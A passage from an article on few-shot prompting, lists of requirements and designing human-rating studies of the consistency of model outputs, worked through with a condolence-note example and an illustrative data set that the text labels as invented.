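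Even when a model meets 85% of the requirements on average, few of its outputs may meet all of them. If it met each of 19 requirements 85% of the time independently, only about 5% of its outputs would meet every one ($0.85^{19}\approx0.05$). Real failures tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but the average is still a poor way to judge a prompt when every requirement must be met.

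Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving some requirements out of the prompt. They used a program to search for the best subset to include, then checked the outputs against the full list. Llama's product descriptions met 92.2% of the requirements on average, up from 83.5%, with prompts about half as long. The program tended to drop requirements that models met anyway. People seem to be poor at spotting these, since models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told to.

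A useful list would therefore contain what the model can't guess. That is hard to draw up in advance, because people often discover a requirement only when an output breaks it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, a user has to read about

$$N=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

of them, assuming she recognises it every time. For a fault like note E's, if it occurred in one run in five, that means 14 notes. For a fault in one run in ten, it means 29.

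The main models in this study are no longer current. Yang and colleagues report similar results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer but also superseded. Today's models can probably follow longer lists of requirements, though the number they can follow is likely still limited.

### Advice for reasoning models

Developers' advice on examples changed when reasoning models arrived. In *Reasoning best practices*, a guide that covers o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said these models needed different prompts from the GPT models of the time. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI recommended starting without examples and adding them only as needed. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the rule as "Try zero shot first, then few shot".

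The evidence for such advice is weaker than its popularity suggests. The tianpan.co blog post *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which worked examples did not improve the performance of strong Qwen2.5 models, and reports that DeepSeek found such examples lowered performance. Both findings concern examples of step-by-step reasoning. A model that can already work through a maths problem may not need examples of how to do so, but it has no information about how the office worker writes to her colleagues unless she provides examples or a description. In the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues, one example did not significantly increase originality on average, but this is little evidence about tone.

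OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* gives more specific advice for the newest models, with ready-made prompts for behaviors that developers may notice in the GPT-6.2 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to write more concisely. The default length can change with the model, which is another reason to state a length if it matters.

Starting without examples is sound advice for the office worker because the examples she has are the wrong ones, and she loses nothing by deleting them.

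### Three prompts for Daniel's note

The evidence suggests how three versions of her prompt should behave. What follows is prediction, because none of these studies tested a condolence note.

The first version is the original prompt, with three slogans and the request. Some runs should produce slogans, and small changes to the request should change how many do. Reordering the slogans should make little difference because they all have the same form.

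The second version has varied examples, each with its own request: one of the slogans, a thank-you letter to a supplier, and a short apology to a colleague for missing a meeting. No single format fits all three, so the pattern that best explains them is that each text fulfils its request. Slogans should become rare. The apology is closest to what she wants, so it should go last in case the old bias towards recent examples survives in some form. If she wrote the letters herself, the notes may also sound more like her.

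The risk with this version is that a phrase from the apology could turn up in the note, as the name Sarah did in stories written with Wordcraft. "I'm sorry I let you down" would puzzle Daniel. Varied examples also wouldn't prevent the fault in note E, because the model can't learn from a thank-you letter whether the office worker had met Daniel's mother.

The third version has no examples and a short list:

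- Write a letter of three or four sentences to Daniel, a colleague whose mother has died.
- I never met her, so don't include any memories of her.
- Tell him that he doesn't need to reply.

The biggest change here should be in the content. Invented memories should almost disappear, because the prompt now specifies what the model previously had to guess. Slogans should also be rare, since there are none to copy and the request names the form. The list leaves out politeness and sympathy, which a current model will almost certainly supply anyway. If notes met each of the three requirements on the list 98.7% of the time, the rate Yang and colleagues found for single requirements, about 96% would meet all three ($0.987^3\approx0.96$).

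Without a sample of her writing, the model will probably write its usual condolence note, and the runs may differ very little. That would hardly matter to Daniel, who gets only one. If she finds the result too bland, she could add one of her own letters to the list, which would supply a tone without bringing back the slogans.

The prediction about memories would be wrong if invented memories were just as common in the third version. In that case, the missing fact would not have caused note E, and the model would be failing to use information in the prompt.

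None of the studies in this section varied how closely the examples resembled the requested text while repeating each prompt on a current model. The 100-run test from the section on task guessing could do this if it added thank-you letters and product descriptions as examples and ran each set of examples with and without the list of requirements. With 100 runs of each prompt, a difference between failure rates of 33% and 11% would be clear, but one between 5% and 1% could still be due to chance.

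## How to measure consistency with users

The predictions about the three prompts for Daniel's note are about what readers would accept, so testing them requires asking people to read the outputs. Automatic measures are cheaper, but none has yet matched people's ratings of consistency.

### What users mean by consistency

For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended work such as story generation and medical question answering. The interviewees wanted a consistent model to keep the meaning or logic of its outputs steady while letting the style and phrasing vary.

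The researchers had no agreed way to decide when two texts are alike. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar. Participants often read five to ten outputs to form an impression. Those who used models to produce artificial data, such as film reviews, needed variety, while those who built products for the public saw randomness as a liability.

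Ten of the 13 participants were PhD students, and all had evaluated model outputs before. An office worker may mean something simpler by consistency, such as whether the prompt works every time. If a study includes only the question "How consistent are these texts?", people will interpret it in different ways.

### One output or many

Many users never see the variation because they look at only one output. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they designed prompts. According to Reif and colleagues' summary, these people routinely "over-generalized from single data points". Some stopped work after the model did what they wanted once, and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure.

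Showing people more outputs doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten, all to the same question. Their questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, though with 19 people the study could easily have missed a real effect. Reif and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that a single answer encourages undue trust.

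In the interviews, one person felt inclined to trust a single answer, but on seeing several different ones thought the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. That is risky, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. On a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother, eight of the ten answers that the paper prints start by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so can't have one. People may take agreement between outputs as evidence that the outputs are right, so a study has to ask about acceptability separately from consistency.

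How the outputs are displayed also matters. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as one graph. Each output is a path from left to right, and paths merge where the outputs share words and split where they differ. In three studies, crowd workers acted as game designers and judged short descriptions of monsters and places, using the graph for some and a plain list for others.

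| Task | People (number analysed) | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more varied | 47 (36) | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 44 (26) | List | 6 points (2 to 10) |
| Compare sets of 20 from two prompts | 40 (40) | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The graph helped people see how varied a set was, and the list helped them find details such as which name appeared most often. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the two. The second result is the least reliable, because 18 of the 44 people ran out of time on one display and were excluded from the analysis. In the first study, the "correct" answer was always the set produced at the higher temperature. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so in some pairs the lower-temperature set may have been more varied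 by chance.

For condolence notes, a plain list is better because a rater has to notice details, such as the invented memory in note E. Reif and colleagues also found that the graph becomes unreadable when outputs are long or share little wording.

### Setting up the study

Suppose the office worker's employer wants to know whether staff can safely reuse a few-shot prompt for a different kind of writing. A researcher could send each request twice, once after three examples of the same kind of text and once after the three slogans, so that only the similarity between the request and the examples changes. This is a fairer test than using the three slogans as examples for both new slogans and condolence notes, where the notes might come out worse just because they are harder to write.

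The researcher picks six everyday writing requests and adds four requests for summaries as a control. If slogans disrupt the summaries as much as the letters, the disruption doesn't depend on how open the task is. If they disrupt only the letters, the source text probably prevents disruption in the summaries.

Before the model produces anything, a separate group of people reads each request with its examples and rates how similar the requested text is to the examples in purpose, form and tone. The ratings come first because anyone who had already seen a request go wrong would be tempted to rate it as dissimilar, which would make the study circular. Some ratings may be surprising. For example, people might rate a party invitation as fairly similar to a slogan.

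The researcher then runs every prompt ten times, with the same model and settings and a new conversation each time, and keeps all the results. Fixing the number in advance keeps the researcher from stopping as soon as a good text appears. With 20 prompts, this gives 200 texts. If a failure happens one time in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of including it at least once, but the chance is only 40% if it happens one time in twenty. A study of this size can compare prompts but can't rule out rare failures.

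Raters see each set of ten texts as a list under the request, without the examples. Each rater gets the sets, and the texts within them, in a different random order. Raters should not know which prompt produced which set. At 40 words a text, the study contains about 8,000 words, which take over half an hour to read, so a break halfway through would be sensible.

### Wording the questions

In the study, one group rates consistency and another judges acceptability and the individual requirements. If the same people did both, someone who had just rejected four notes might reuse that count as their consistency score.

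The consistency question could read: "All ten texts answer the same request. Ignoring differences in wording, how many of them serve the same purpose, so that the sender could swap one for another?" Each point on the scale has its own description.

| Score | Largest group of texts that do the same job |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four or fewer |
| 2 | Five or six |
| 3 | Seven or eight |
| 4 | Nine |
| 5 | All ten, even if the wording differs |

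Counts leave less to interpretation than labels like "fairly consistent". Raters still have to decide which texts are interchangeable, which is the judgement the study is designed to collect. Ten useless but interchangeable slogans should score 5, because the question is only about consistency.

To measure acceptability, people read one text at a time and answer yes or no to "Would you send this as it stands?" They then tick the requirements the text meets. For Daniel's note, the requirements might be to address him, express sympathy, take the form of a letter and contain no invented facts. For a summary of the canteen memo, they might be to give the dates and the discount and add nothing false.

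Earlier studies worded their questions differently. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated ten outputs for each of 288 prompts, mostly with GPT-3. (This is not the team that studied the order of examples.) For prompts that asked for a particular style, such as flowery writing, raters used a five-point scale from −2 to 2 to say how far they agreed that each output fulfilled the prompt. Although the raters saw a definition of the style, their agreement was only 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect. GPT-3's scores are out of date, but raters today would probably find it no easier to agree on how flowery a passage is.

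For *Estimating LLM Consistency*, 2,976 people each rated five pairs of outputs from 0 ("completely dissimilar") to 5 ("completely equivalent"), with an example for each score. This measures sameness of meaning, which isn't quite what the office worker needs. Note A tells Daniel to take his time, and note C offers him company at lunch. A careful rater might give that pair a 2 or a 3, though either note would be suitable. The method also needs many ratings. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, and at least five people rated each pair in the study. With five ratings per pair, the 20 sets here would need 4,500 ratings. Three people scoring each set as a whole would give only 60.

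Instead of using a scale, the researcher could show people the two sets for one request side by side and ask, "If you had to use one text picked at random, which set would you want it to come from?" Direct comparison can reveal differences that separate ratings miss. In the GROVE studies, people rated the graph and the list separately on seven-point scales, and none of the questions showed a significant difference, but the same people strongly favoured the graph when asked to choose between the two for judging variety.

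But a choice shows only which set is better, even if both are bad. A single overall choice can also hide a trade-off. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the summaries overall. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. If the raters had only picked a favourite, their choices would not have shown which quality decided it. The scale should therefore be the main measure, with the side-by-side choice as an extra question at the end.

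### A small data set worked through

The results in the table are invented. Each cell has the consistency scores from three raters, followed by the number of texts out of ten that most of the second group would send.

| Request | After three examples of the same kind | After three slogans | Gap in average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence note | 5, 4, 5 (9 acceptable) | 2, 2, 3 (5) | 2.33 |
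| Resignation letter | 5, 5, 5 (10) | 4, 3, 4 (8) | 1.33 |
| Birthday toast | 4, 3, 4 (8) | 2, 1, 2 (4) | 2.00 |
| Apology to a customer | 4, 4, 5 (9) | 3, 3, 4 (7) | 1.00 |
| Party invitation | 4, 3, 4 (8) | 4, 4, 4 (1) | −0.33 |
| Complaint to a landlord | 5, 4, 4 (9) | 3, 2, 2 (5) | 2.00 |
| Summary of canteen memo | 5, 5, 5 (10) | 4, 3, 4 (8) | 1.33 |
| Summary of meeting minutes | 5, 4, 5 (9) | 5, 5, 4 (10) | 0.00 |
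| Summary of sales report | 5, 5, 4 (10) | 4, 3, 4 (8) | 1.00 |
| Summary of news article | 5, 4, 5 (9) | 4, 4, 5 (9) | 0.33 |

For the six writing requests, consistency averages 4.28 after suitable examples and 2.89 after slogans, a gap of 1.39 points. The six gaps have a standard deviation of 0.98, so the standard error of their average is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{0.98}{\sqrt{6}}\approx 0.40$$

With only six values, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from about 0.4 to 2.4. Slogans made the outputs less consistent, but the effect could be anything from slight to very large.

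The calculation uses six gaps, one per request, although they come from 18 pairs of ratings. The three ratings of a set all describe the same ten texts, so they aren't independent evidence about other requests. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to 0.23 and make the result look much more certain than it is. Adding raters would hardly reduce the standard error, and halving it would take about 24 requests.

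Unlike the other requests, the party invitation produced slightly more consistent outputs after the slogans, because the prompt failed in nearly the same way every time: nine of the ten invitations came out as slogans. Over all six requests, raters would send 53 of the 60 texts written after suitable examples and 30 of the 60 written after slogans, a gap of 38 percentage points (interval 19 to 58).

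The ticked requirements can show why texts were rejected. Suppose 24 of the 30 rejected texts in the slogan condition had the wrong form and the other six contained invented facts, while all seven rejected texts in the other condition contained invented facts. Better examples would then have corrected the form without reducing the number of texts rejected for invented facts.

For the four summaries, the gap in consistency is 0.67, about half the gap for the writing requests. The difference between the gaps is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.50 ($\sqrt{0.40^2+0.30^2}$), so chance could easily explain it. The control would need more than four requests to show whether the source texts helped.

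If the raters had only chosen the better set for each request, and their choices had matched these averages, the suitable examples would have won five of the six writing comparisons. Six flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The scale gives stronger evidence from the same texts because it also records how large the gaps are.

### Checking whether the raters agree

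These averages mean little if the raters were judging different things. A common check is Krippendorff's alpha, which also shows whether LLM judges repeat their verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the sets at random. A negative value means raters disagree systematically. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that the measure also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

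Disagreement on a rating scale can be the squared difference between two scores. For the writing requests, two raters of the same set differ by an average of 0.56 on this measure, and two scores picked from anywhere in the writing results differ by 2.33:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.56}{2.33}\approx 0.76$$

Squaring assumes that the steps between scores are equal. An ordinal version does not, and it suits this scale better, though it is harder to calculate by hand. Either is better than a measure that ignores the order of the scores. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policy from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa, which counts a 1 against a 2 as complete disagreement, gave lower figures than the ordinal alpha.

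Alpha for the summaries is only 0.32, although the raters disagreed by almost the same amount as before (0.58). No two scores for the same set differ by more than a point. Alpha is low because nearly all the summaries scored 4 or 5, so even random scores in that range would mostly match. The same thing happens in real studies. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that people judging chatbot answers agreed 83% of the time, yet their alpha was only 0.48. Anyone reporting alpha should also give the plain rate of agreement.

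The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the sets:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{set}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{set}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. For the writing requests, the three variances are 0.98, 0.12 and 0.16, so the ICC for one rater is 0.78. When the study averages the ratings of three raters, the last two variances shrink to a third, and the ICC rises to 0.91.

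Rater 2 was the strictest, with an average of 3.17, compared with 3.75 and 3.83 for the others. This lowers the ICC but hardly affects the study's main result, because every rater scored both conditions. The gap between the two conditions was 1.50, 1.33 and 1.33 for the three raters.

### What agreement to expect

Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.67 or 0.80, but they describe the same values differently. *iRULER* (2026), a study of feedback on essays, counts values above 0.80 as reliable. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compared first drafts of model summaries with revised versions, describes 0.78 as substantial agreement. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) would class the same value as moderate.

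Agreement depends heavily on what people judge. The table adds figures from three more studies of human raters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people trained in creative writing and 516 general readers chose between literary passages by people and by models. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) covers meeting summaries, and *LOOMSUM* (2026) covers summaries of long documents that contain tables.

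| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary style, trained writers | κ = 0.58 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary quality, trained writers | κ = 0.41 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary style, general readers | κ = 0.10 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary quality, general readers | κ = 0.08 |
| *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* | Facts in meeting summaries | α = 0.84 |
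| *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* | Fit to the reader's knowledge | α = 0.68 |
| *LLM-ReSum* | Choice between two summaries | α = 0.78 |
| *LOOMSUM* | Qualities of long summaries | α = 0.48 to 0.60 |

Kappa (κ) also corrects for chance, but its values aren't directly comparable with alpha's. Even so, people clearly agree more about whether a summary has its facts right than about whether a literary passage is good. They don't always agree about summaries, though, as the last row shows. The contrast is sharpest with short factual answers. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), three volunteers judged whether pairs of answers to reworded questions were consistent, and their kappa was 0.9.

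Agreement also varies between qualities of the same text. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people rated the same Korean essays. The intraclass correlation for organisation was 0.62 for one reader and 0.83 for the average of three, but the one for creativity stayed low even after averaging.

### Taste, carelessness and unclear questions

Low agreement can reflect differences in taste as well as carelessness. Two attentive people may disagree about note C because one finds "come and find me" warm and the other finds it too familiar. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less than trained writers because of their diverse tastes. They point out that these readers still had a clear preference as a group, choosing passages by GPT-4o and other models of its generation for quality more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the readers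 weren't careless, but half-attentive readers with a slight shared preference could produce the same pattern.

Asking people some questions twice gives better evidence because it shows whether they agree with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with five questions.

Showing some sets twice can help distinguish raters with unusual taste, who will score a set about the same both times, from careless raters, who often won't. In the employer's study, three of the 20 sets could appear again near the end, with their texts in a new order.

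Items with an obvious answer are another useful check. In a small test for *Estimating LLM Consistency*, 20 people rated pairs of texts, including one identical pair. Seventeen gave the identical pair the top score, and the other three gave it 4, 3 and 0. The main study then dropped the highest and lowest rating of every pair before averaging. This limits the effect of one inattentive rater, but it also removes sincere minority opinions.

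The instructions may also cause disagreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, raters judged summaries of product reviews in two rounds, and alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Fuller guidelines helped them agree on which information was relevant, though practice may have helped too.

But researchers can push raters too hard to agree. Raters for *LLM-ReSum* had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice tasks before they could begin, so the study's design produced some of their later agreement. That requirement is reasonable for judging whether a summary covers its source. In a study of whether readers would welcome a condolence note, however, training all raters to the same standard removes the differences the study should measure.

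Some judgements about writing are more than a matter of taste. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model could convey a concept to another through labelled texts. Some concepts, such as a comedian's voice, seemed likely to remain out of reach even for larger models, but people had moderate to high agreement on 76% of them. A low alpha on a narrow question, such as whether a note sounds like an advertisement, is therefore a reason to check the question's wording and the raters before attributing the disagreement to taste.

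When readers disagree because their tastes differ, the average can mislead. If half the readers would send note C and half never would, an average of 50% describes none of them. The study should then report the two groups separately.

### What the result would show

From these invented figures, the employer could conclude that the three slogans made this model less dependable on everyday writing requests like these six. Each request was run both with and without the slogans, so the difficulty of the requests can't explain the gap. By the acceptability counts, the model produced about four fewer usable texts in every ten with the slogans.

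The employer couldn't conclude that all distant examples would do the same harm. Slogans are unusually short and uniform, and three product specifications might have caused less trouble. Testing that would take at least one more set of distant examples. Finding out whether staff should replace the slogans or just delete them would take a third condition with no examples.

The result would hold only for the version of the model the researcher tested. Unlike the office worker, the raters did not know Daniel, so she might reject a note that all three of them would send.
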